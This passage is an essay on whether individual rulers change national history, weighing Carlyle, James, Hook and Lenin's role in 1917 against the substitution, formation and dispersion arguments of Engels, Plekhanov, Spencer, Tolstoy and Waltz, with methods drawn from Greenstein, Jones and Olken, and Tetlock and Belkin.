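# Whether Individual Leaders Change the Course of National History: The Evidence

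## What it means for a leader to change history, and how it can be tested

Historians, political scientists and economists have argued since the nineteenth century about how much a nation's course depends on its ruler. Jones (2008), in *National Leadership and Economic Growth*, describes the two extremes. Thomas Carlyle attributed great events to the acts of a few individuals, while Leo Tolstoy and Karl Marx attributed them to broad social and technological forces and gave rulers little or no role. Most twentieth-century social scientists leaned towards Tolstoy and Marx. Interest in rulers revived after about 2000, partly because researchers found better ways to separate the effects of a leader from those of other events at the time.

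The claim that leaders matter can mean several things. Between 1959 and 1961, a famine killed many millions of people in China after Mao Zedong, chairman of the ruling Communist Party, had forced peasants into huge collective farms. One question is whether China would have had that famine under another chairman.

The claim that Mao changed China's history could mean any of four things. The first is that his acts mattered, because the peasants would have eaten if nobody had ordered the communes and the grain quotas. The second is that a different chairman would not have given those orders. The death toll does not prove this, since every plausible rival might have given them too. The third is that Mao's values explain the orders, because he set production targets above peasants' lives. He may instead have misjudged what the fields could yield, believed false reports, or needed a triumph to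 hold off his rivals, and a kinder man with the same bad information might have done as much harm. The fourth is that his effect persisted, where persistence means the survival of a leader's policies or values after that leader has lost power or died. Even a policy that kills millions may be dropped by the next government within a few years.

A leader effect is the difference it makes to an outcome, such as growth or deaths, that one person rather than another holds power. Mao had a leader effect on the Great Leap Forward famine only if his actions affected it and another chairman would have acted differently. A structural explanation attributes the famine to economic, social, institutional or ideological conditions that would have produced much the same result under another leader. Both explanations depend on a counterfactual claim, which is a claim about what would have happened if one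 stated fact, here who held power, had been different.

### Acts and actors

The standard terms for separating the importance of an act from the importance of the person who performs it come from the political scientist Fred Greenstein. In *The Impact of Personality on Politics*, Greenstein (1967) distinguished action dispensability, which is whether events would have been the same without the act, from actor dispensability, which is whether another person in the same place would have acted the same way. An act can matter even if the actor is dispensable. Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to declare war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The request mattered a great deal, but it is hard to think of a plausible president of 1941 who would not have made it. The opposite happens when an eccentric ruler gives orders that nobody else would have given and his officials quietly ignore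 them.

Greenstein concedes in a note that "actor dispensability" is a slightly misleading name, because it refers to whether the actor's personal characteristics, rather than the actor, are dispensable. His first term was "substitutability", which he still recommends for rough reasoning about how other available actors would have performed in comparable circumstances. The comparison depends on who was available. In 1958 the alternatives to Mao were lifelong communists like Liu Shaoqi, who stood second in the party, or Zhou Enlai, the premier. The narrower the pool from which a system draws its rulers, the more alike the candidates will be and the smaller the leader effect, however extreme the ruler looks from outside.

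Greenstein adds that a skilled ruler changes the situation in which he later acts, so an observer who takes conditions at one moment as given will underestimate him. By 1958 the Chinese Communist Party was in large part Mao's own work, and a historian who blames "the party" for failing to stop him may be blaming something Mao had built over two decades. An observer can also overestimate a ruler. Greenstein holds that one act changes events only where the situation is open to reshaping, and he warns that it would be circular to prove such openness merely by pointing out that someone did the reshaping.

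### How much a ruler is free to do

All of this applies only to rulers who have some room to choose. Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts (2020), in *Studying Leaders and Elites*, point out that research on leaders' personal traits depends on the often unstated assumption that leaders have some discretion. They expect traits to matter more in foreign policy, where leaders have relatively wide discretion, than in legislators' recorded votes.

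A constraint is anything that can stop or reverse a leader's decision, such as a parliament, a party, a court, an army or an election. An autocracy is a regime in which voters cannot remove the ruler through free elections. The statistical studies usually identify autocracies by a low score on the Polity index, which rates countries each year from -10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). The rating is coarse, and two one-party states can score about the same even if a committee governs one and a single man governs the other. Political scientists therefore also use the term personalist regime for an autocracy in which power rests with one person rather than with a party, army or royal house.

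### Why a good or bad record proves little

According to Jones, China's economy grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent a year after his death. Jones thinks leaders do matter, but warns that the difference in this one case could be a coincidence rather than an effect of Mao's leadership. There are good reasons to distrust any comparison of this kind.

New leaders tend to take power during economic slumps. Jones cites work by John Londregan and Keith Poole showing that coups are less likely when growth is good, and work by Ray Fair showing that American voters are less likely to re-elect a president during a recession. A general who seizes power at the bottom of a slump and rules during the recovery will seem to have managed the economy well, though it might have recovered just as fast under the man he deposed.

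Circumstances also influence who becomes leader. Krcmaric and colleagues give the example of a country that picks a leader with military experience because it expects a conflict. If the conflict then happens, it looks in the data as though leaders with military experience cause wars.

Luck also affects how a country performs under a leader. Jones reports that the correlation between a country's growth in one decade and the next averages only 0.3, which means that the earlier decade accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in the later one. Harvests, commodity prices and foreign wars all affect growth, and whoever is in office gets the credit or the blame. Jones takes this volatility as a reason to study leaders, since they too change every few years, but it is equally a reason to expect that some mediocre leaders will govern during decades of fast growth.

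Those three problems make leaders look more important than they are, but similarity between successive leaders can make them look less important. If a chairman dies, his protégé replaces him and nothing changes, it may seem that individual leaders do not matter, when the party may only have chosen the same sort of person twice. If the only available successors were protégés, the dead chairman was dispensable in Greenstein's sense, but the smooth succession still does not show what a ruler with quite different values would have done.

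### Letting chance change the leader

Researchers deal with some of this by looking for natural experiments, in which chance rather than a researcher decides who undergoes a change, so that a comparison can show cause. A heart attack or a plane crash can remove a ruler at a time unrelated to the economy. Chance can also determine whether an assassin's bullet hits and, under hereditary rule, who is born heir to the throne. A close-election regression discontinuity compares places where a candidate barely won with places where a similar candidate barely lost, on the reasoning that a difference of a few votes is nearly random.

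With enough such events, researchers can test whether growth, war or spending shifts more after a change of leader than it would by chance. If it does, that is strong evidence that leaders matter on average but weak evidence about any one leader, because an ordinary swing in a single country's growth can easily hide or mimic the effect of a death.

These designs have other limits. Chance may determine when a ruler goes, but the usual powerful people still choose the successor. The removal sometimes changes other things too. Krcmaric and colleagues give the extreme case of Rwanda in 1994, where President Habyarimana's death in a plane crash triggered a genocide, so no before-and-after comparison could isolate the effect of changing presidents. More fundamentally, they point out that a design that holds structure constant to isolate the leader can detect a leader effect, but cannot compare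 how much the leader and the structure each contribute.

The influence of a leader's values is even harder to test this way. Krcmaric and colleagues list four ways a leader's background may affect events: beliefs and values, competence and skills, material interests, and how others perceive the leader. In their example, if politicians who served in the army fight more wars, military life may have given them martial values, made them better at using force, or earned them a reputation for toughness among their rivals. Scholars rarely run tests that distinguish between these explanations. If economic growth jumps after a dictator dies, the jump alone is not enough to tell whether he was cruel, incompetent or badly advised.

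### Examining one ruler

Studying leaders' values requires looking at particular rulers: what they wrote, what their subordinates told them, what they did once they knew the consequences, and what their possible replacements wanted. This is counterfactual history. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, argues that it differs from ordinary history only in degree, though many historians have treated it as a parlour game. E. H. Carr disapproved of counterfactuals, yet he insisted that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that socialism would have developed differently without him.

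Lebow's method for judging a leader's importance matches Greenstein's discussion of available actors. To weigh Mikhail Gorbachev's part in ending the Cold War, Lebow would study the careers of the other men who might have taken over the Soviet Union in 1985, and infer their policies from their past commitments and the situation they would have faced. Plenty of evidence exists on all of these.

Rules separate counterfactual reasoning from guesswork. The best known are the six criteria Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). In summary, a counterfactual should make a small and plausible change, state the causal chain, and agree with what is already known.

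| Criterion | What it requires | Applied to the Chinese famine |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | State which fact changes and which outcome should follow | Mao dies of a stroke in 1957, Liu Shaoqi succeeds him, and fewer people starve in 1959–61 |
| Logical consistency | The principles linking change to outcome must fit each other and the change itself | If the party was strong enough to remove Mao, the argument cannot also assume that it was too weak to restrain Liu |
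| Historical consistency (the "minimal-rewrite rule") | Alter as few well-established facts as possible | A death from illness passes; a China that never had a revolution fails |
| Theoretical consistency | The links must agree with well-established theory | For instance, on how farmers work when they cannot keep what they grow |
| Statistical consistency | The links must agree with well-established statistical regularities | For instance, on how often a poor harvest alone leads to mass starvation |
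| Projectability | The links must yield predictions that hold up elsewhere | If zealous officials caused the deaths, provinces with more of them should have lost more people |

A counterfactual can be logically inconsistent in ways that are easy to miss. The economic historian Robert Fogel claimed that the nineteenth-century American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways, partly because Americans would have invented the car engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a theory of invention that implies cars would have arrived fifty years early should also imply that railways would have been invented.

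Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, objects to the minimal-rewrite rule because a far-fetched change can still reveal a real cause. That seems right, but Virmajoki also grants that the rule suits anyone who wants to show that events were contingent, meaning that they could easily have gone another way. Arguments about leaders are usually of this kind, so the rule should stay. The demand for "well-established" theory is harder to meet, because political scientists have little of it. Tetlock and Belkin themselves worried that each school of thought would invent the counterfactuals that suit it.

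Lebow thinks robust counterfactuals are very hard to build even with good rules. He imagines someone arguing that if Mozart had lived to sixty-five, a new musical style would have held back romanticism, and with it nationalism, and there would have been no world wars. If each of five steps in such a chain has an even chance, the whole chain has a probability of about 3 percent, and with eight steps the probability falls below half of one percent. This is a serious objection to long, detailed stories, but a weaker one to a claim like "no famine under Liu", which could come true by any of many routes (smaller communes, lower quotas, an earlier retreat).

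Changing the leader also changes the situations the leader faces. Had Richard Nixon won the very close election of 1960, he would plausibly have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, where John Kennedy chose a blockade. But Lebow observes that Nixon might well have sent American troops into the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and that with Fidel Castro overthrown there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in. Later events can also undo the effects of a change. Lebow cites Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker, who argue that the Spanish Armada came close to succeeding in 1588, but that if it had, England would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon under Philip II's less capable heir. Claims that a ruler's influence lasted are therefore the hardest to defend, because they depend on the longest chains of cause and effect.

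The wording of the question also affects the answer. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when every more violent end became impossible. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the experts saw substantially more contingency when asked about the violent alternatives. Historians who spend much of their time imagining other outcomes may therefore come to overestimate how easily those outcomes could have happened.

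We can't rerun 1958 with Liu in charge, but we can test parts of a historian's case. In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) propose that scholars write down what they expect closed archives to contain and how confident they are, then check when the files open. Making these predictions, which they call retrodictions, guards against hindsight bias, the habit of believing afterwards that one had guessed correctly all along. In their example of an implicit guess that failed, at least one historian concluded that Churchill and Roosevelt's friendship had effectively ended the issue of Britain's First World War debts to the United States in 1940. Newly found documents show that the debts continued to irritate the two governments for decades.

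A historian who believes that Mao knew of the starvation and pressed on anyway can predict which reports should be in Mao's files and what dates they should have. There are no such records of how Liu would have acted as party chairman, because he never held that post, so the historian can only infer it from what Liu said and did in the post he had.

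## The case that individuals decide

The most quoted statement of the view that individuals decide history comes from Carlyle's *On Heroes, Hero-Worship, and the Heroic in History*, lectures he gave in London in 1840. The history of the world, he said, "is but the biography of great men". His heroes included rulers such as Cromwell and Napoleon, as well as prophets, poets, priests and men of letters.

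Carlyle left some room for circumstances. He held that hunger and oppression were the prime cause of the French Revolution, according to Times Higher Education's *Masters or slaves of their time?*, and in his lectures he compared ordinary times to dry fuel waiting for lightning. But he denied that a need produces the person who can meet it. He said that some ages had called loudly for a great man and had gone to ruin because none came.

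He had no good explanation for where great men come from, apart from Providence. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer replied that a great man who does not come from heaven must be a product of his society, so the society is the real cause. The American philosopher and psychologist William James gave the best answer to Spencer.

### Accidents of birth

In *Great Men and their Environment*, a lecture the *Atlantic Monthly* printed in October 1880, James borrowed his argument from Darwin. Earlier naturalists had supposed that giraffes got their long necks by stretching to reach tall trees. Darwin separated two sets of causes. Accidents inside the embryo produce the long neck, and tall trees only determine whether an animal with one survives.

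William James thought that exceptional people arise independently of social conditions, and that society then adopts or rejects them. He reasoned that social conditions cannot explain the difference between a genius and a dunce, because the same parents, living in the same conditions, may have one and then the other. If society adopts an exceptional person, he changes it, and the change rules out some later possibilities, much as a young man who takes a job in a counting-house gradually loses the chance to enter the ministry. Two societies that start alike can therefore become very different because different people were born in them.

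James thought that what individuals could do depended on their times. "Not every 'man' fits every 'hour'", he wrote, and Cromwell and Napoleon needed their revolutions. He also thought that some outcomes were predictable. An observer could have predicted long beforehand that Germany and Italy would each unite if somebody started the process. Nobody could have predicted that both would do so under one dominant state rather than as federations, because that depended on Napoleon III, Bismarck and Cavour all holding power at the same moment.

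James's examples are weaker than his reasoning. He asked whether England would have had its imperial ideal if Robert Clive, who later won Bengal for the East India Company, had succeeded in shooting himself as a young man in Madras. The question is a good one, but James did not consider who else the company might have sent to fight. He also explained Sardinia's long torpor by saying that no patriot of sufficient ability had been born there, and his only evidence for this was the torpor itself. The Sardinian argument has the same fault that James found in Spencer's disciple Grant Allen, whom he accused of waiting until after the event to show that each nation's character suited its geography.

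James's argument also requires that few people could take a given leader's place. If a country of thirty million people contains a few hundred with Bismarck's gifts, it matters little if one of them dies in infancy, because another could replace him. The argument therefore needs either very rare gifts or a bottleneck that lets only a few people near power. James partly saw this, since he credited social change both to people of genius and to those whose "accidental position of authority" was critical. For rulers, the bottleneck seems more important, because few people are ever in line to govern and nobody picks them by searching the whole population for talent.

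### Eventful and event-making people

In *The Hero in History* (1943), Sidney Hook, an American philosopher who had once been close to Marxism, took up James's argument against the Marxists. Friedrich Engels had claimed that if Napoleon had never lived, another man would have filled his place. Hook asked how Engels could know this. A great social need may be necessary for a great man to appear, but nothing guarantees that it is sufficient.

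Hook's main contribution was to distinguish two kinds of people who change events. An eventful person acts at a fork in history and determines which branch it takes, but needs no special quality to do so. Hook's illustration is the Dutch boy of legend who saves his town by putting his finger in a hole in the dike. The Spectator's 1945 review of the book gave the emperor Constantine as Hook's historical example, since his conversion to Christianity had vast results, whatever one thinks of the man. An event-making person helps to create the fork and improves the chances of the chosen branch through unusual intelligence, will or character.

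In Greenstein's terms, the eventful person's act is indispensable, though almost anyone in the same place might have performed it. The event-making person is indispensable too, because a substitute would have failed or would not have tried. A ruler can be eventful merely by inheriting a throne at the wrong moment, so Hook's scheme allows leaders to change events without being great, which makes his version easier to defend than Carlyle's.

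### Lenin in 1917

Hook's test case was the Russian Revolution. He judged the revolution of February 1917 inevitable. Crowds filled the streets of Petrograd, then the capital, and the tsar abdicated within a week (Merridale, 2017, *Lenin and the Russian Revolution*). Vladimir Lenin, leader of the Bolshevik wing of Russian socialism, was in exile in Zurich and played no part in it. But Hook argued that the Bolsheviks would not have taken power that October without him.

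Before Lenin returned, a Provisional Government of liberals shared power uneasily with the soviets, the elected councils of workers and soldiers. Lev Kamenev and Joseph Stalin, the senior Bolsheviks in Petrograd, offered that government conditional support. The writer Tariq Ali says in an essay for Verso Books that a large majority of the Bolshevik leadership was ready to compromise on many key issues.

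Lenin arrived on 3 April (Russian dates in 1917 were thirteen days behind Western ones). Germany had let him cross its territory, hoping he would weaken Russia's war effort. His April Theses opposed any support for the Provisional Government and called for an end to the war, the nationalisation of land, and a state run by the soviets instead of a parliamentary republic. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, published them with a note from Kamenev saying they were Lenin's personal opinion. The party's Petrograd committee voted them down by 13 to 2. Within three weeks a national party conference had adopted most of the programme.

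By autumn the Bolsheviks had majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets and had to decide whether to seize power. Lenin had been in hiding since July. Trotsky, in *The History of the Russian Revolution*, counts 111 days in which Lenin could barely meet the party's Central Committee. Lenin sent the committee letters demanding an immediate rising. It shelved them, and he then offered to resign from the committee. On 10 October he came to a meeting in disguise, and the members present voted 10 to 2 for insurrection. Kamenev and Grigory Zinoviev, two of his oldest associates, voted against. Fifteen days later the Bolsheviks held the capital.

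Leon Trotsky was the only Bolshevik who might have replaced Lenin in 1917. Kamenev and Zinoviev opposed the October rising, and Stalin had followed Kamenev's line in March. Trotsky chaired the Petrograd Soviet and wanted a Bolshevik-led rising as much as Lenin did, but he had joined the party only that summer, after years of quarrelling with it, and had little of Lenin's authority over its leaders. In his diary in 1935, he wrote that the revolution would have happened without him if Lenin had been present, but that without Lenin he doubted he could have overcome the Bolshevik leaders' resistance.

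An essay in The New York Review of Books calls a similar passage in Trotsky's *History* an "un-Marxist admission". The passage is valuable as evidence partly because it goes against his own doctrine. But it also suited him, because Stalin had driven him into exile, and in this account Stalin is one of the men who would have missed the chance.

Hook's case is stronger for April 1917 than for October. In April, Lenin took a position that nearly all his senior colleagues rejected, and the party came to adopt it. Some of the rank and file, especially in the factory districts, already leaned toward it, so the Bolsheviks might have moved left by the summer anyway. But by then they would have shared the blame for the government's failures, as the other socialist parties did.

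Lenin wanted a rising in September, without waiting for the national Congress of Soviets. The World Socialist Web Site (2017), a Trotskyist publication, describes how Trotsky preferred to act in the soviets' name. Events in October followed his plan more closely than Lenin's. If Lenin had died that September, the Provisional Government might still have fallen, perhaps to a coalition of socialist parties, which several leading Bolsheviks wanted. But the Bolsheviks would probably not have governed alone, so Lenin's effect was still very large.

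The choice of counterfactual matters too. By biographers' accounts, Lenin nearly drowned in December 1907 while crossing breaking ice in the Gulf of Bothnia with drunken guides. Had he died then, the Bolsheviks would have lost his ten years of party-building as well as his leadership in 1917, and it is hard to say what Bolshevism would have been. A German refusal to let his train through in 1917 is a much smaller change, because it removes only Lenin and leaves the war, the soviets and the party as they were.

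Some writers go much further than Hook. Szamuely (1970), in *The greatest revolutionary*, wrote that without Lenin "the whole further course of world history would have been different". He may be right, but the evidence about Petrograd committees bears on who governed Russia in 1918. It is much weaker evidence about the world in 1970, because linking Lenin to that world requires the kind of long causal chain that Lebow distrusts.

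### Statesmen and war

Historians kept writing about rulers, but political scientists largely stopped. Krcmaric and colleagues trace the change in the study of international relations to Kenneth Waltz, whose books explained war and peace by the structure of the international system. Byman and Pollack (2001), in *Let Us Now Praise Great Men*, set out to reverse this. They open with Prussia in January 1762, worn down by six years of war against France, Austria and Russia. Empress Elizabeth of Russia then died, and her heir, Peter III, admired the Prussian king, Frederick the Great. Peter made peace and Prussia survived, although neither the balance of power nor Russia's institutions had changed that month.

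Byman and Pollack examine five sets of cases: Hitler, Bismarck compared with Kaiser Wilhelm II, Napoleon, Saddam Hussein of Iraq compared with Hafez al-Assad of Syria, and Ayatollah Khomeini's conduct of Iran's war with Iraq. From these they hypothesize that leaders set a state's aims, shape its strategy and increase or reduce its diplomatic and military strength. They also hypothesize that leaders who tolerate risk or have delusions or grandiose visions make war or instability more likely.

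They also state when personality should matter most:

- when one person holds most of the power;
- when pressures from abroad, from domestic politics and from the bureaucracy conflict or give no clear direction;
- when circumstances are fluid, as in a revolution or the collapse of an old order.

Russia in 1917 met the last two conditions but not the first, because Lenin had to win votes in committee. Russia under Peter the Great did meet the first condition.

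These hypotheses are more useful than Carlyle's maxim because evidence could prove them wrong, but the cases are a weak test of them. Byman and Pollack chose rulers already famous for their effect on events, and nearly all of them faced weak constraints, so the cases show that personality can decide matters of war but not how often it does. The comparison of Bismarck with Wilhelm is the best of the five because both men led the same country, though Germany's relative strength grew between the two. Parasiliti (2001), in *The First Image Revisited*, disputed Byman and Pollack's call for more attention to leaders' personalities, including in decisions to go to war.

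According to *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005), the military historian John Keegan thought that a reader could learn twentieth-century politics from the lives of Lenin, Stalin, Hitler, Mao, Roosevelt and Churchill. Roosevelt and Churchill are the better test of this claim because, as democratic leaders, they governed under real constraints. In February 1933 a gunman in Miami shot at Roosevelt, then president-elect, and fatally wounded the mayor of Chicago instead. If Roosevelt had died, the next president would have been John Nance Garner, who later broke with him over much of the New Deal. In 1931 a car knocked Churchill down in New York. If he had died, the most likely prime minister in May 1940 would have been Lord Halifax, who that month wanted to explore peace terms through Italy. Neither example proves that the outcome would have been different, but in both cases the likely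 replacement disagreed with the leader on the main question of the day.

In his essay *Mass Effects in Modern Life*, Churchill sided with the view of history as "the tale of exceptional human beings." He then asked whether mass processes were already freeing mankind from the control of individuals, especially in the English-speaking countries.

### What the view predicts, and the charge of hindsight

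If individuals decide, an accidental change of leader should often be followed by an unusually large change in what happens to the country. This could go in either direction, since the dead ruler may have been better or worse than the next one. The change should be larger where Byman and Pollack's conditions hold.

People who hold this view disagree about how often individuals matter. James saw individual influence everywhere, in politics, art and manners, so it would count heavily against him if many rulers died and nothing unusual followed. Hook thought that history could go in significantly different directions only now and then, and that leaders were nearly interchangeable the rest of the time. His version is consistent with many uneventful successions, which makes it more plausible than James's but harder to test with averages.

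The most common objection to this case is that it rests on hindsight. We call people great because they were close to great events, then cite their greatness to explain those events. Tolstoy thought leaders were little more than labels that later generations attach to events that would have happened anyway. Keegan's list is open to this objection, since nobody could have written it in 1900. Reverence adds to the problem. Soviet scholars compiled a twelve-volume chronicle of Lenin's life, as *Lenin—Beyond Reverence* notes, and a day-by-day record of one man will make him look central to everything.

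Part of the reply comes from records made before anyone knew the outcome. The Petrograd committee voted 13 to 2 against Lenin in April, when he was an émigré with an unpopular programme, so admirers did not invent his isolation later. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Lenin's opponents saw October as one man's work at the time. Such records show that a leader differed from the people around him, but not that the country would have gone another way without him.

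The stronger reply is to study leaders who were not chosen for their reputations. Jones and Olken collected every national leader between 1945 and 2000 for whom growth figures exist, and identified those who died in office of illness or accident. Such deaths happen to leaders regardless of their greatness, so the list includes obscure presidents as well as famous ones. If growth changes more after these deaths than at other times, hindsight cannot be the reason.

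## The case that circumstances decide

Those who think circumstances decide history accept that rulers give orders and that some rulers are remarkable, but they deny that the ruler explains the result. They give three reasons, which writers often confuse. The substitution argument is that somebody else would have done much the same. The formation argument is that a society makes its rulers before they can act on it. The dispersion argument is that a command has no effect until many people carry it out. The three arguments are independent, and some are stronger than others.

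### Another man in the same place

Engels gave the substitution argument its best-known wording in *Engels to Borgius*, a letter of January 1894. He thought it pure accident that Napoleon, "that particular Corsican", became the military dictator whom an exhausted France needed. Without Napoleon, the substitute might have been good or bad, "but in the long run he will be found". As proof, Engels said that such a man had always turned up when he became necessary, naming Caesar, Augustus and Cromwell.

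This is poor proof, because a list of men who turned up leaves out the occasions when nobody did. But Engels asked Borgius not to weigh each word too carefully, and he expected accidents to even out only over long periods and wide fields. It is fairer to judge the argument by the version that Georgi Plekhanov, a founder of Russian Marxism, published four years later.

Plekhanov's *On the Role of the Individual in History* argues that individuals can change the "individual features" of events but not "their general trend", which depends in the end on a society's productive forces, meaning its tools, techniques and labour. One of his examples is the Seven Years' War, in which Louis XV's mistress, Madame de Pompadour, protected an incompetent general named Soubise. France lost the war and its best colonies, and Plekhanov accepted that the king's character had therefore affected France's economic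 development. But he argued that it could do so only because French society gave the king such power, and that the same weakness for women in the king's cook would have had no historical significance.

Plekhanov's best example is the coup that brought Napoleon to power. By 1799 the Directory, the five-man executive of the French Republic, could not keep order. Emmanuel Sieyès, one of the five, wanted a general, a "good sword", to help him replace it. The first candidate, Joubert, died in battle at Novi that August (Plekhanov mistakenly wrote Jourdan). Politicians then mentioned Moreau, Macdonald and Bernadotte, and only later Bonaparte, who took power in November. This is much better evidence than Engels's list, because the conspirators lost their first choice by chance and still carried out the coup with another general within three months.

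Plekhanov also explained why such substitutes are hard to see. When Napoleon became military ruler, he shut every other general out of the role, so their abilities stayed hidden and his looked unique. Plekhanov called this an optical illusion. He thought the illusion was weaker in science, where one person's success seldom blocks another's. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, so we know Darwin had a substitute. But a country has only one ruler at a time, so historians never see what the runner-up would have done.

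The weakness in Plekhanov's argument is how much he counted as a mere feature of events. He imagined a more peaceful general in Napoleon's place, who would not have provoked all of Europe and would have died in his palace in Paris. The old Bourbon dynasty would never have returned, and a liberal monarchy might have come in 1820 or 1825 instead of 1830. Plekhanov thought France's internal life would have differed little. But Europe would have avoided most of the Napoleonic Wars, which killed several million people. If those wars are only a feature, the "general trend" must be as broad as the rise of the French middle class, and almost any ruler could have been replaced without changing that. The claim that another leader would have produced the same result is much easier to defend for broad outcomes over long periods than for a particular war.

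### When substitution works

Plekhanov stated the argument's main condition, that the individual can be replaced, in a passage about free will. In his example, an event needs a certain sum of circumstances, including one person's work. If that person stops working and someone of equal force steps in, the event happens on time. If nobody does, it may happen later, less fully, or not at all. Shaw (1988), in *Plekhanov on the role of the individual in history*, judged Plekhanov's treatment of free will unsatisfactory and largely irrelevant to Marxism, but the example is useful here.

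For a ruler, this means that a rival must share his aim, be able to achieve it, and reach power before the opportunity passes. The coup of 1799 met these conditions fairly well, although Moreau hesitated and Bernadotte stayed out. Russia in 1917, Hook's example against Engels, met them poorly because most of Lenin's senior colleagues did not share his aim.

A leader's effect depends on how many rivals could replace him. Suppose a leader would certainly have carried out some plan but dies first. Each possible successor has a 30 percent chance of sharing his aim, independently of the others, and any successor who shares it will carry out the plan. If only one successor gets a turn before the opportunity passes, the plan's chance of going ahead drops from 100 to 30 percent, so the leader effect is 70 percentage points.

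If two successors get a turn, the plan fails only if neither shares the aim. The chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, so the plan now has a 51 percent chance. In general, if each of *n* successors has a chance *p* of sharing the aim, the plan's chance of going ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance that each successor carries out the plan | 1 successor | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
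| 5% | 5% | 10% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 15% | 15% | 28% | 39% | 56% | 80% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 66% | 83% | 97% |
| 60% | 60% | 84% | 94% | 99% | over 99% |

With ten successors at 30 percent each, the dead leader made a difference of only three percentage points, which is close to what Engels had in mind. The result changes quickly if any of the conditions fails. If only half of those who share the aim have the skill to achieve it, the 15 percent row applies instead of the 30 percent row, and the chance that at least one of five successors succeeds falls from 83 percent to 56 percent. If rulers usually stay in office for ten years and the opportunity lasts for ten, there is time for only one successor, so only the first column applies, however many rivals are waiting.

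Whether successors' aims are independent of one another matters as much. Successors who rose through the same party may all share an aim or all lack it. In the extreme case, where there is a 30 percent chance that all of them have the aim and a 70 percent chance that none does, the plan has the same 30 percent chance with ten successors as with one.

The calculation also assumes that nobody can undo the plan. That is roughly true of uniting a country or abolishing a monarchy, but each ruler can reverse a tax or a system of farming. The chance that such a policy is in force under the tenth successor is still 30 percent, and it matters a great deal who that successor is.

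The top row is less comforting than Engels's letter, because if each ruler has a 5 percent chance of starting an irreversible disaster, a line of ten rulers has about a 40 percent chance of starting at least one. As one ruler replaces another, such a disaster becomes likely in the long run, but the individual ruler still determines which generation suffers it.

### What the ruler inherits

Spencer argued against Carlyle that a society produces its leaders. His central sentence, in *The Study of Sociology* (1873), is "Before he can re-make his society, his society must make him." He argued that Shakespeare needed a language that a hundred generations had enriched, and that James Watt could not have built a steam engine in a tribe without iron. Likewise, Helmuth von Moltke, who commanded Prussia's armies against France in 1870, could not have won great campaigns without a nation of some forty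 million to supply disciplined soldiers.

Some of Spencer's other examples depend on the race theories of his day, including a claim that no Newton could be born to certain African peoples. Those theories are false, but his examples of languages, tools and armies are enough to support his argument.

Spencer compared admirers of great men to someone who marvels at the grain of detonating powder that fires a cannon without mentioning the main charge, the shell or the gun. The comparison is good, but it can also support the other side. The gun and its charge explain why a shell can sink a ship, but not why the gunner fired that day or at that ship. Similarly, inherited resources explain how much a ruler can do, so a ruler's choices matter more in a powerful state.

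The argument that circumstances form leaders also fails to explain why contemporaries differ. Kamenev and Lenin grew up in the same empire and belonged to the same party, yet in October 1917 Lenin pushed for an armed uprising and Kamenev opposed it. The formation argument is most useful as support for the argument that another leader would have done the same thing, since successors trained in the same beliefs are more likely to share a dead leader's aim.

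Spencer conceded that capable leaders were nearly all-important in early societies, whose history was mostly war. He expected their importance to fade as societies grew larger and more complex, because new institutions and habits would appear without any king planning them. Germany in 1933 is evidence against that forecast, since it was among the most complex societies in the world and fell under one man's rule within months.

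Marx's position is less extreme than Spencer's. In *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852), he wrote that men make their own history, "but they do not make it as they please", because they act in circumstances handed down from the past. His subject was Napoleon's nephew, who won the French presidency in 1848 and overthrew the republic three years later. In the preface to the 1869 edition, Marx said he had tried to show how class struggle had enabled "a grotesque mediocrity" to play a hero's part. He complained that Victor Hugo had made Louis Bonaparte look great by blaming the coup on him alone.

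Marx was right that Louis-Napoleon had little to recommend him except his name. He won nearly three-quarters of the vote in 1848, much of it from peasants who remembered his uncle, Napoleon. That memory weakens the claim that the first Napoleon was replaceable. The circumstances of 1848 included the legend of one particular general, and a President Moreau or Macdonald would have left a different legend, or none. An apparent structural cause in one generation may be the effect of an individual in an earlier one.

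### Orders and the people who carry them out

Tolstoy made the most radical of these arguments in *War and Peace* (1869). He conceded that there would have been no war in 1812 if Napoleon had not ordered his troops to advance into Russia, but argued that there would also have been no war if all of Napoleon's sergeants had refused to serve a second term. He therefore treated great men as labels for events, and called a king "history's slave".

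Tolstoy supported this view with an argument about commands. Napoleon spent years giving orders for an invasion of England and never attempted it, yet he invaded Russia, which he had wanted as an ally. According to Tolstoy, a ruler issues a great many orders, people carry out the few that fit the course of events, and historians forget the rest. He compared this to a group of men hauling a log. Each has an opinion about where it should go, the log ends up where one of them suggested, and afterwards everyone believes that man gave the order.

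To judge a ruler's influence, historians need to count the forgotten orders that came to nothing as well as the ones that seem to have worked. But Napoleon's failure to invade England has an ordinary explanation. The Royal Navy controlled the Channel, and he faced no such constraint on the road to Moscow.

The comparison with the sergeants is weaker still. Everyone in the army contributed to the war, but they did not have equal power to prevent it. A soldier who refused alone would have faced punishment and changed nothing, because the army could spare him. Tens of thousands would have had to refuse together, each trusting the others to do the same, whereas Napoleon could have stopped the invasion by changing his mind. Tolstoy himself described an army as a cone with the commander at its point, and the commander can coordinate soldiers who cannot easily coordinate against him.

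The dispersion of power limits rulers in some circumstances but does not make them irrelevant. A ruler's orders achieve less when soldiers desert, officials stall or peasants hide their grain. The argument is strongest when an order needs the willing work of many people, and it weakens as the ruler needs fewer people.

### Pressure from other states

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz argued that rivalry between states makes different rulers behave alike. No world government protects states, so each must look after its own safety. States that do this badly suffer, and others copy what works. Waltz expected rulers of every character and belief to arm themselves and form alliances against threatening powers.

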